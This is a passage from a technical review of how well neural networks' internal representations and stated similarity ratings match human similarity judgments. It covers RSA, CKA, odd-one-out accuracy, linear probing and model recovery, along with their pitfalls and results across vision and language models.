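| Wolf and lorry | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Spearman correlation with people | | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Models 1 and 2 each swap two adjacent ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Model 3 swaps ranks 1 and 4, so Σd² is 18 and the correlation is 0.49. These scores don't show which pairs are out of place. Models 1 and 2 score the same, even though Model 1 places a dog closer to a cat than to a wolf, while Model 2 differs from people only in whether a cat or a wolf is less like a lorry.

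With more items, a single error has even less effect. A thousand images make 499,500 pairs, and each image appears in only 0.2% of them, so a model could put one object in completely the wrong place and its score would barely drop.

A correlation can also be high because the items fall into a few broad groups. Suppose the items are animals and vehicles, and 80% of the variation in both matrices comes from whether the two items in a pair belong to the same group. If the remaining variation in one matrix is unrelated to that in the other, the correlation is still 0.8, even though the model doesn't match people's judgments of which animals are more alike.

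### Two other scores

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. Researchers first subtract the average vector from every vector, in each system separately. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the centred vectors of item i in the two systems, let Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all i and j, including the diagonal. The score is 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it is never negative. To use it with human judgments, researchers need vectors for people too, such as those of a space fitted to odd-one-out choices.

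CKA and RSA can differ sharply. In the first section, we stretched a plane with prototypes at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (2, 4) to twice its height. CKA between the original and stretched versions is 0.81, which looks like good agreement. But the pair that was farthest apart is now the closest, and the Spearman correlation of the distances is −0.5. Three items are too few for a real study, but the example shows that a value such as 0.81 means little until we know what other systems score on the same items.

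Odd-one-out accuracy uses people's choices directly. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compute the cosine similarity of each pair of images in a triplet:

s(i, j) = xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

The model's odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair, and its accuracy is

number of triplets where the model and the person pick the same image / number of triplets

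Random guessing gets a third of triplets right on average. The four items in the table make four triplets, and if people choose according to their own ranking, Model 1 gets three right, Model 2 gets all four and Model 3 gets one. This score therefore separates Models 1 and 2, which RSA could not do. Model 2's error doesn't affect the score because no triplet has "cat and lorry" or "wolf and lorry" as its most similar pair.

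Each score ignores certain changes to a representation.

| Score | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks | Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the space, or anything else that keeps the distances in the same order |
| CKA | Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the space |
| Odd-one-out accuracy with cosines | Rotating the space, changing the length of any vector, or anything else that keeps the same pair closest in every triplet |

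### Linear probing

All of these scores can be applied to a model as it is, which researchers call zero-shot evaluation. In linear probing, they first fit a matrix W that transforms every vector, and measure similarity as

s(i, j) = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ)

They choose W to maximise the probability of people's odd-one-out choices, using the same exponential rule as SPoSE, the method for finding interpretable dimensions. A penalty on W limits overfitting. Muttenthaler and colleagues penalised large entries in W. Avitan and Golan instead penalised departures from a uniform scaling, so that a very strong penalty gives back the original model rather than one that gives every choice equal probability.

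The case for fitting W is that a network may contain the right information in the wrong proportions. If it represents both colour and kind of object but gives colour ten times as much weight as people do, its raw similarities will look wrong, and a simple reweighting will correct them. But W can also undo differences between models. If a second model's vectors are y = Mx, where M is any invertible matrix, then

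(WM⁻¹)y = Wx

so a probe can give both models exactly the same similarities. The stretched plane, which did so badly on RSA, would do as well as the original one after probing.

Probing can also change which model looks more human. In Avitan and Golan's comparison of 20 vision models, the classifier ConvNeXt fell from sixth to 16th after probing, even though its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 53.5%. SimCLR, which learned without labels, rose from 17th to fifth (38.8% to 56.9%). The gap between the best and worst models also shrank from 16.8 percentage points to 8.9.

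### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

If one of 20 networks produced a set of judgments, that network should predict them best. Avitan and Golan tested whether linear probing meets this requirement, called model recovery.

They first fitted a full matrix W for each network to 4.5 million human judgments from THINGS. They then adjusted how decisive each fitted network was, so that its simulated answers varied about as much as human ones. In each simulation, one of these networks, the source, produced artificial answers to new triplets. They then returned to the original representations of all 20 networks, including the source, fitted a new W for each to the artificial answers, and used it to predict answers about images not used in the fitting. The simulation succeeded if the source made the best predictions. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data, 30 with each network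 as the source.

With a few thousand training triplets, the method identified the source in fewer than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 triplets, a typical number for a small study, it was right in fewer than half. Accuracy then levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets.

These errors matter more because the method also confuses networks that differ in training or architecture. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the winner had been trained in the same way as the source (with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text) 73.7% of the time. The winner matched the source's architecture type, convolutional or transformer, 70.3% of the time.

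The errors were also systematic. One network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, repeatedly ranked first at predicting data that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own answers. Differences in the size of W do not explain this, since reducing every network to 500 dimensions did not help.

A better explanation is how much the fit to human judgments changes each network's dissimilarities. Avitan and Golan measured this change as 1 minus the correlation between the dissimilarities before and after the fit. It was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.55 for EfficientNet B7, one of the networks that the method often failed to identify. Networks with large changes tended to lose to other networks when they were the source, and to predict other networks' answers poorly when they were candidates.

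This makes sense because every source had already been adjusted towards the same human judgments. Each source's artificial answers reflected its adjusted geometry, but in the test it started from its original geometry. Another model whose original geometry was already close to the human one needed less adjustment.

The second factor was how many dimensions the source used after fitting. Avitan and Golan estimated this from the variance λ along each of the representation's main directions:

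effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Four directions with equal variance give an estimated dimensionality of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7. The estimate was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet B7. Sources with high values were harder to identify, perhaps because noisy answers give less information about each of many dimensions. This result is less certain than the one about shifts, because it was not significant with a different estimate of dimensionality. Both results are associations across only 20 networks.

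Giving W less freedom makes the source easier to identify but the predictions worse. Avitan and Golan compared no W, a diagonal W that can only reweight existing features, a narrow W with few columns, and a full W. The 20 networks' average accuracy on human judgments was about 43% with no W, 49% with a diagonal W and 55% with a full W, while the rate of correct identification fell as freedom increased. A full W is therefore the better choice for predicting human choices, but the network that predicts them best is not necessarily the one whose own representation is the most human.

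They suggest three ways to ease the trade-off. One is to choose better images, especially ones on which the candidate models disagree, because random triplets often don't distinguish the models. Another is to limit W to transformations that are plausible for people, for example by using what is known about how people differ. The third is to build models that need less correction. The 80% figure applies only to this task and set of networks, and a larger set of networks would probably give a lower figure.

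### The same similarities from different features

Scores can also mislead without any fitting. Suppose one system represents animals only by their size, and another only by how low their calls are, and that a mouse, a cat, a cow and an elephant are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on both scales. The six distances between pairs of animals are the same in both systems, so the correlation is 1, although the systems share no features. If we add a bittern, a bird about as large as a cat (2) with a call about as low as a cow's (3), the correlation drops to 0.69.

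In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the false agreement a mimic effect and its dependence on the choice of items a modulation effect. They produced both effects in image networks. They trained one network on ordinary photographs from ten classes, and others on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. The networks trained with the pixel learned to use only that, so they classified marked images perfectly but were close to chance when the pixel was missing.

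In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart in the image. On marked images, the RSA score between this pixel-reading network and the ordinary one was almost as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's distances. On unmarked images, it was low for all the pixel-reading networks.

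To address the possible objection that nobody arranges real photographs this way, Dujmović and colleagues ran another test with recordings from human visual cortex and photographs from earlier studies. This time they placed the pixels without consulting the brain data, putting those for animate things near one another, those for faces near one another, and so on. The pixel-reading network matched the brain recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did. Real categories are nested in the same way, and dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in colour, texture and shape, so a model that used only one of these features could get credit for using the others.

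They say that their results do not show that such confounds explain any published score. To find out, researchers would have to remove possible confounds from the images one at a time, which is hard with photographs because they have so many features.

### Simple features can dominate

A network may also use a feature that hardly affects its similarities. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and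 the hard one for about 5%.

A simplified version shows what this does to RSA. Suppose a network represents the easy feature as a or −a on one axis and the hard one as b or −b on another. The squared distance between two inputs is 4a² if they differ on the easy feature only, 4b² if they differ on the hard one only, and 4a² + 4b² if they differ on both. If a² is ten times b², then over a large balanced set of inputs the squared distances correlate with those of a network that represents only the easy feature at

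10 / √(10² + 1²) = 0.995

and with those of a network that represents only the hard one at 1/√101, or 0.10. The network computes both, but RSA makes it look almost identical to one that computes half as much.

Lampinen and colleagues found that two trained networks that had learned the same hard features sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy ones. The networks still used the hard feature, because shifting the representation along its direction changed the network's answer about that feature but not its other answer.

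Easy features take up more of a network's representation than hard ones, mostly for two reasons. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, with different intermediate steps, so networks that give the same answers may arrive at them differently.

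Similarity scores could miss a distinction that people care about. A model might match human judgments well because it separates broad categories, such as animals and vehicles. A rarer distinction might barely affect the score, even when it decides how the model classifies a particular case.

### Different similarities from the same information

The opposite error is also possible. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four units that encode a direction. The units' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit outputs the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative.

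If the units prefer north, east, south and west, each of these four directions activates one unit, and the dot product of any two different directions' vectors is 0. If all the preferences are rotated by 45°, each direction activates two units equally. Neighbours such as north and east then share one unit and have a dot product of 0.5, while north and south share none and still have a dot product of 0. A later layer can recover the direction exactly from either code, but north is closer to east than to south only in the second.

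More generally, they show that two codes have the same dot products for all inputs only if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. Networks can do the same job without being related in this way. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the distinctions people make.

### Measures that disagree

Even the choice of distance within RSA can change the result. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten classified images about equally well. The researchers then measured how dissimilar each pair of 1,000 test images was in each copy's final layer. One copy's dissimilarities explained on average 44% of the variance in another's with correlation distance, and 74% with Euclidean distance.

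Different measures can also rank networks differently. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared 43 image classifiers with recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. For each pair of categories, such as cars and faces, they found the axis that best separates the two in each system, then correlated the images' positions along the two axes. This ignores any variation that doesn't help tell the categories apart. More accurate classifiers tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. On an earlier benchmark, based largely on predicting neural responses with linear regression, more accurate networks were more brain-like, at least up to a point. The studies also used different networks and data, so the measures may not account for the whole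 difference.

The philosophical paper *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as shared between a network and a brain. It concludes from such disagreements that RSA alone cannot determine which of these mechanisms matter for recognising objects.

### What RSA is still good for

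Dujmović and colleagues criticize the inference from similar matrices to similar mechanisms, not RSA itself. They recommend using RSA to test a specific hypothesis, for example by building a matrix from the brightness of the images and checking whether it matches the data.

A bolder defence is that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same similarities represent things in the same way. On this view, the system that measures size and the one that measures pitch represent the four animals alike. Dujmović and colleagues reply that psychologists usually want to know which features a system responds to, and that the two systems would differ on the bittern anyway.

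RSA is relevant to whether networks arrange concepts as people do, even if the networks use different features, because it compares the arrangements. A high score can mislead when it is used to predict what a model will do with new kinds of items. A model that matches human similarity judgments by using different features may not match them on those items.

RSA and CKA also fit no parameters to the data, so a high score is unlikely to come from overfitting. Avitan and Golan describe earlier tests in which one network's noiseless activity stood in for the brain data. CKA identified that network's design whenever the design was among the candidates, but was poor at telling convolutional networks from transformers when it was missing. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds methods for checking whether a result would hold for other people and other items, and validates them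 with simulations and resampled brain recordings.

### Checks for a careful study

A score needs a noise ceiling, since people disagree about many triplets. But reaching the ceiling doesn't prove that a model has everything people have. In one of the comparisons by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained on hard features matched each other less well than they matched networks trained on easy features. The easy-feature networks would therefore have reached a ceiling based on agreement among the hard-feature networks, although they could not do the hard tasks.

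A linear probe has to be tested on images left out of the fitting, because new triplets of the same images can't show whether the fitted matrix W generalizes. THINGS has 1,854 images, and several of the networks that Avitan and Golan tested have 2,048 features or more. When there are more features than images, the image vectors can be linearly independent. If they are, some W can move the 1,854 points to any positions, so even a network with random weights could reproduce human similarities for those images.

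The score also depends on which layer is compared. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that for classifiers trained in the standard way, the final class scores matched people's choices better than the layer before them, while for networks trained with other objectives, the earlier of the two was often better. Using the same layer for every network could therefore favour one kind of training. Researchers who report the best of several layers should choose it using different data from those used for the final score.

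Differences between copies of one network limit how finely anyone can rank models. Mehrer and colleagues recommend testing several copies with different starting weights. They also found that the copies were much more consistent for the averages of the ten classes (88% shared variance with correlation distance) than for individual images (44%). A study of broad concepts may therefore need fewer copies than a study of how a network arranges the members of each concept.

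Reporting more than one measure shows whether the ranking of models depends on the measure, and model recovery tests whether the chosen measure can identify the right model. Recovery needs no new human data, but it is slow. Avitan and Golan estimate that their 10,800 main simulations would take nine to ten days on eight graphics processors. Even perfect recovery would leave some doubt, because the human mind, which produced the real judgments, is never among the candidate models.

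## How closely do current models match human similarity judgments?

In 2018 Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths compared five image networks with people's similarity ratings of photographs. The photographs came in six sets of 120, including animals, fruits and furniture, and people rated pairs within each set. Five networks were too few to show why some match people better than others, since any two may differ in design, size and training at once.

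### Objective, data and size in image networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested many more networks and compared groups that differed in only one respect. They scored each network by its odd-one-out accuracy on the THINGS photographs, where guessing scores 33.3% and the noise ceiling is 67.2%.

Across all the networks, accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.10 with odd-one-out accuracy. The number of parameters (the adjustable weights in a network) made no difference. Scores varied widely with the training objective (the quantity a network is trained to improve), even among networks with the same design, but differed little between designs when the objective was the same.

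Two of the networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, learn to give altered copies of one photograph similar representations and different photographs dissimilar ones. They matched human similarity judgments better than three networks trained only to make the copies' representations similar, although those three did better on ImageNet.

Training data also mattered. After linear probing, the best networks were those trained on captioned photographs or on a very large private collection of labelled images. They scored between 60% and 61.5%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The caption-trained networks had nearly the same scores even though they were trained on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap. VICE, which is fitted directly to people's choices, reaches 64%.

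Even without probing, the caption-trained networks made almost no errors on triplets where VICE predicted that people would strongly agree, whereas networks trained only on ImageNet made many. The caption-trained networks' remaining errors therefore seem to be mostly on triplets where people's preferences are weaker.

The ranking of networks also depended on the concept. Before probing, caption-trained networks were among the worst at triplets in which the similar pair were vehicles, while ImageNet networks were the worst at an animal concept. Most networks did poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty.

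These results also hold outside the odd-one-out task. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same effects of training objective and training data in two smaller studies, in which 20 people arranged 118 or 144 photographs on a screen. The linear transformation they had fitted to THINGS improved the match there too, so it had captured something that generalizes beyond the THINGS photographs.

### Shepard's law in vision models

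According to Shepard's law, similarity falls steeply with distance at first and then levels off. Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025), in *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, looked for this curve in 26 vision models, using the photographs and ratings from 2018. They measured the distance between two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their vectors in the model's final hidden layer. They sorted the pairs into 100 bins, averaged the distances and human ratings in each bin, and fitted four kinds of curve to the averages.

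Curves fitted better than straight lines in all the models, and 84% of the quadratic curves bent in the direction Shepard's law predicts. The best fit was a Gaussian, which explained 86% of the variation. This departs slightly from the law, because a Gaussian in its usual form is nearly flat at short distances, where an exponential curve is steepest. But few pairs of photographs were very similar, so there is little data on that part of the curve.

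The 86% describes bins, not individual pairs. Each set has 7,140 pairs, or about 71 per bin. Averaging 71 ratings divides their random variation by 71, so a curve that explained only 20% of the variation between individual pairs could explain

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/71) = 95%

of the variation between bins. A model could thus follow Shepard's law closely on average and still be a poor guide to how similar people find two particular photographs.

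Carstensen and colleagues also compared the models' distances with distances in spaces built from the human ratings by multidimensional scaling. The models' distances explained 87% of the variation, compared with 8% for simple differences between pixels. The paper does not say whether this comparison used single pairs or averages, and it gives no noise ceiling.

Language seems to help here too. CLIP models, which learn to match photographs with captions, consistently produced curves with some of the most human-like shapes. Word embeddings of the photographs' labels, such as "tiger", did much worse, so an object's name alone is not enough. In VGG11, an older network, the expected curve appeared reliably only in the last four hidden layers.

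### Asking a model for its ratings

In all of these studies, researchers computed similarities from a network's vectors. They can also ask a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, how similar two images are. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models rate the similarity of photographs of rocks on a scale from 1 to 9. The models rated all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs, which showed 30 types of rock with 12 photographs each. For comparison, the researchers computed distances between the photographs' vectors in a CLIP model and in ResNet-50, an image classifier.

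Most models correlated strongly with human ratings averaged for each pair of rock types, and the vision-language models had the highest correlations. The correlations were modest for individual pairs of photographs. Most of these pairs had only one or two human ratings, which probably limits how high any model could score, but the study doesn't estimate a noise ceiling.

Sanders and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's similarities into an eight-dimensional space. They rotated and stretched each space to fit the human one, whose dimensions include lightness, grain size and shininess. They then correlated the rocks' positions in the two spaces on each dimension. Two unrelated sets of 360 random points would correlate at about 0.13 on average after such a rotation.

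They also tested whether the spaces could predict behaviour. In an earlier experiment, people learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. They used each space in an exemplar model, which compares each rock with remembered examples, to predict how often people chose each category.

| Source of the space | Average correlation with human dimensions | Variation in people's choices explained |
|---|---|---|
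| Human ratings | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o (two prompts) | 0.75 | 89.1% and 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's choices better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o provides a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible given how few ratings each pair of rocks had. Alternatively, GPT-4o may recognise some types of rock and rate two rocks of the same type as more similar. This would help predict the choices of people who had been taught those types, even if the rocks didn't look more alike to them. GPT-4o's advantage almost disappeared when the exemplar model could also weight the dimensions and use five more that people had rated. The model then explained 92.1% of the variation with the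 human space and about 92.8% with GPT-4o's.

Qwen had the highest average correlation with the human dimensions but predicted people's choices worse than GPT-4o, Llama or the human space. One reason may be that the researchers rescaled each dimension separately before computing the correlations. Qwen could then get a high correlation even if it gave lightness far too much weight, but the basic exemplar model can't correct that weight when predicting choices. With weights and the extra dimensions, Qwen's space explained 89.4%.

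The models matched human judgments least well on colour. The correlation for hue, from red to green, was 0.75 for Qwen, 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.09 for CLIP and 0.01 for ResNet-50. When GPT-4o's space had ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings therefore reflected hue, but the eight-dimensional space mostly left it out.

### The same model, asked and measured

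We can't tell from the rock data whether asking a model to rate similarity gives more human-like results than comparing its vectors, because the researchers took the ratings and the vectors from different models. Two other studies used both methods on the same models.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the human odd-one-out experiment with models. They collected about 4.7 million choices from both GPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the 1,854 THINGS objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received photographs. They then fitted a 66-dimensional space to each model's choices using SPoSE, which earlier researchers had applied to human choices.

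The 66-dimensional spaces predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's. Each space predicts the choices of the system it came from, so these figures do not measure agreement between models and people. The noise ceilings were 65.1%, 73.8% and 67.2%, respectively, so the spaces cover about 74% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling for both models and 91% for people.

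The spaces grouped objects into familiar categories. Du and colleagues assigned each object to whichever of 18 categories, such as animals and vehicles, had the nearest average position. This method was right for 83.4% of objects in GPT-3.5's space, 78.3% in Gemini's and 87.1% in the human space, compared with about 10% by chance.

One test compared the similarities that two open models state with the similarities between their internal vectors, which anyone can read. It used 48 objects, for which a space fitted to people's choices correlates at 0.90 with the human similarities.

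| Model | Stated similarities and human ones | Internal similarities and human ones | Stated and internal similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (images and text) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Qwen2-VL's answers were much more human-like than the cosines between its vectors. Both could still be based on the same information, because the model processes its vectors further to answer, and that processing can give some features more weight than a plain cosine does.

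Small language models show the opposite pattern. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 of them on 2,539 word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers asked the models the same question, and separately checked which of the two words had an internal vector at a smaller angle to the third word's vector. They scored both answers against the majority choice, where random guessing would score 50%, and reported the accuracy of the vector comparison for each model's best layer.

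Fifteen of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. The table shows six of them, along with their versions from before this tuning.

| Model | Internal, before instruction tuning | Internal, after | Stated, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
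| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size had little effect on internal accuracy, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had found for images, but a large effect on stated accuracy. The smallest models here did no better than guessing when asked, although their vectors matched human judgments about as well as the vectors of models many times larger. The OpenELM models almost never gave a valid answer, yet their internal accuracy was 77% to 82%.

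Linhardt and colleagues suggest that internal similarity may set a rough upper limit on how well a model's answers can match people's. Du and colleagues' result for Qwen2-VL is evidence against a strict limit, unless another layer of the model would have scored much higher than the vectors they used.

Several of these models reached human level, since an average person agreed with the majority on 82% of the triplets. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%, so 82% is not a noise ceiling. Even the best models missed about a sixth of the majority choices. Choosing the best of many layers on the same triplets may have raised the internal scores slightly.

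The layer with the highest accuracy varied between models. Accuracy tended to increase up to the later layers, but it rose steadily through the first two thirds of the network in OpenELM 1.1B and peaked twice in Gemma 2 2B.

### Instruction tuning, width and images

The largest comparison of language models relies on stated similarities. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 THINGS concepts, such as "lion" and "banjo". They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third, and fitted a 30-dimensional space to its answers. They then rotated, shifted and scaled this space to fit the space from the 4.7 million human judgments. The score is the share of variation in the human positions that the fitted model positions explain:

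R² = 1 − remaining squared error / total squared variation in the human space

The best model, an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.49, and the worst, GPT-J, scored 0.03. Without a noise ceiling, we don't know how much higher a model could score. The fitting method probably isn't limiting the scores, since two methods applied to the same human judgments of 77 concepts gave nearly identical spaces (R² = 0.99).

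Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score, even when Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other differences between the models. It raised the score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.10 to 0.46, and that of Gemma 2 9B from 0.18 to 0.44. They conclude that instruction tuning brings models' representations closer to people's. But they measured answers, and a model that has not learned to follow requests may answer badly even if its representations are close to people's. The word triplets help to separate the two effects. In Gemma 2 9B, internal accuracy rose only from 77% to 82% after instruction tuning, so most of the improvement in its answers probably came from getting better at answering. In Qwen 2.5 7B, internal accuracy rose from 66% to 79%, so the internal similarities changed too.

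Larger models also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.45 between the number of parameters and the score. But size had no significant effect once the analysis included the other factors. A model's width, the number of values it uses at each layer, still had a significant effect. So did the length of text it can handle, perhaps because developers who extend this length also improve the rest of the training. The results were similar for 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". This evidence is correlational, since nobody trained models that differed in only one of these respects.

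Training on images did not make language models more human-like in this comparison, although captions had done so for image networks. Language models that had also trained on images scored about the same as the others, and slightly lower once the analysis controlled for other factors, but the comparison included only a few such models.

Training on images may still help with particular kinds of knowledge. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,442 single words on qualities such as emotion and sensory experience, rather than ratings of similarity. In the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on emotion and other qualities that don't depend on the senses, but less well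 on sensory and motor experience. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. A test that averages over all kinds of concept, as Studdiford and colleagues' does, could easily miss such a gain.

### Remaining differences

Some of the models' errors follow a pattern. Most people say that "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat" than "rat" is, but every model that Linhardt and colleagues tested before instruction tuning had "rat" closer. People also matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models matched it with "dishwasher". It seems that people sometimes match words for things that go together, while the models match words for things of the same kind. The evidence for this pattern is a small set of examples, and the question didn't specify which kind of closeness to use.

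The models' similarities also poorly predict how much people disagree. If two words are almost equally close to a third in a model's space, we would expect people to be split between them. But the correlation between how close the two words were to a tie in the model and how evenly people split was below 0.4 in all the models, whatever their size.

Models can find it harder to match human similarity judgments within a category than to match the category itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that image networks represent food and animals well, but the language models tested by Studdiford and colleagues arranged the members of these categories less like humans do than the members of any other category. The results are compatible because the first test mostly measures whether two animals are closer to each other than to some other object, while the second measures which animals are closest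 to which.

Part of the mismatch in that study may have arisen because people saw photographs while the models read only names. A photograph shows that a "bow" is a knot with two loops, whereas the word could also mean a weapon or a bend at the waist. The models did match people less well on words with several meanings, and better on concrete words and typical members of a category.

A model that perfectly matched average human judgments would still miss differences between people. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, found that models of brain activity fine-tuned on average judgments still failed to reflect which people made similar judgments.

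### Newer models

Among the open models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, had a correlation of 0.74 with the match to people, so general ability usually goes with human-like similarities. They also tested GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on that benchmark but matched people less well than several open models with much lower scores on standard benchmarks, and less well than some far smaller models. fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, also came notably close to the human space.

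GPT-5.4 was tested only by prompting, because its developer does not release its internal vectors. We therefore don't know whether its internal similarities match human judgments more closely than its answers do, as they did in the smallest open models.

*CogGym*, a collection of psychology experiments for models, includes other recent systems. These experiments mostly measure something other than similarity, and they too rely on prompting. As *CogGym* (2026) reports, the models' average responses explained the following shares of the variation in people's:

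| System | Text experiments | Image experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The newer GPT model was clearly closer to people than GPT-4o on images, but not on text.

Researchers can still measure internal similarities in embedding models, which developers use for search and which output vectors rather than text. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested several of them against human comparative judgments. Text models agreed with people 57% to 69% of the time, and models that also handle images agreed 52% to 57% of the time. If each comparison had two possible answers, the models that handle images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

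## Do convex regions and human-like similarities go together?

Training usually makes concept regions more convex, and many networks match human similarity judgments much better than chance. Experiments have found that the two properties increase together in some layers but diverge in others. Since there is also no geometric guarantee that they occur together, researchers can't reliably infer one by measuring the other.

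### One property without the other

Suppose three objects are at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). Stretching the first axis by a factor of four moves B to (4, 0) and leaves A and C in place.

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 4 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Odd one out | C | B |

The stretch keeps straight lines straight, so every convex region stays convex. If people choose C as the odd one out, only the original space matches their choice, but any measurement of Euclidean convexity gives the same result for both spaces. The stretch also changes cosines. The vector (1, 2) is at 63° to the first axis and 27° to the second, and the stretch swaps these angles.

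The graph convexity score depends on distances, but it gives little information about how whole categories are arranged. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that a classifier has to keep its classes separable but could arrange them in any way.

For example, suppose a network gathers each of 27 equally large categories into a tight, connected cluster, and scatters the clusters at random. Every category then has a graph score of 100%. In a random triplet of objects, exactly two belong to the same category about 11% of the time. If people always choose the third object in these cases, the network gets them all right. In the other 89% it can only guess, so its odd-one-out accuracy is

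0.107 + 0.893 × 1/3 = 0.40

This is only slightly better than guessing and far below the noise ceiling.

Human-like similarities don't guarantee convexity either. If apples are at 1 and 3 on a line, lemons at 2 and 4, and cars at 21 and 23, then the car is the odd one out in any triplet of an apple, a lemon and a car, and people would probably agree. But a lemon lies between the two apples, so "apple" is not convex. The THINGS triplets would not reveal this, because they use only one photograph of each object.

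A model's space would have to match a human space much more closely to ensure that the same categories are convex in both. If every distance in the model's space equalled the corresponding distance in the human space, the model's points would be a rotated, shifted or mirrored copy of the human ones, so any category convex in one space would be convex in the other.

### Twelve networks, layer by layer

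Dorszewski and colleagues measured both properties in three families of image transformer (ViT, BEiT and data2vec). They tested a pretrained and a fine-tuned version of each family at two sizes, 12 and 24 layers. During pretraining, ViT learned from labelled photographs, while BEiT and data2vec learned to predict hidden parts of photographs. Fine-tuning trained all of them to classify ImageNet photographs.

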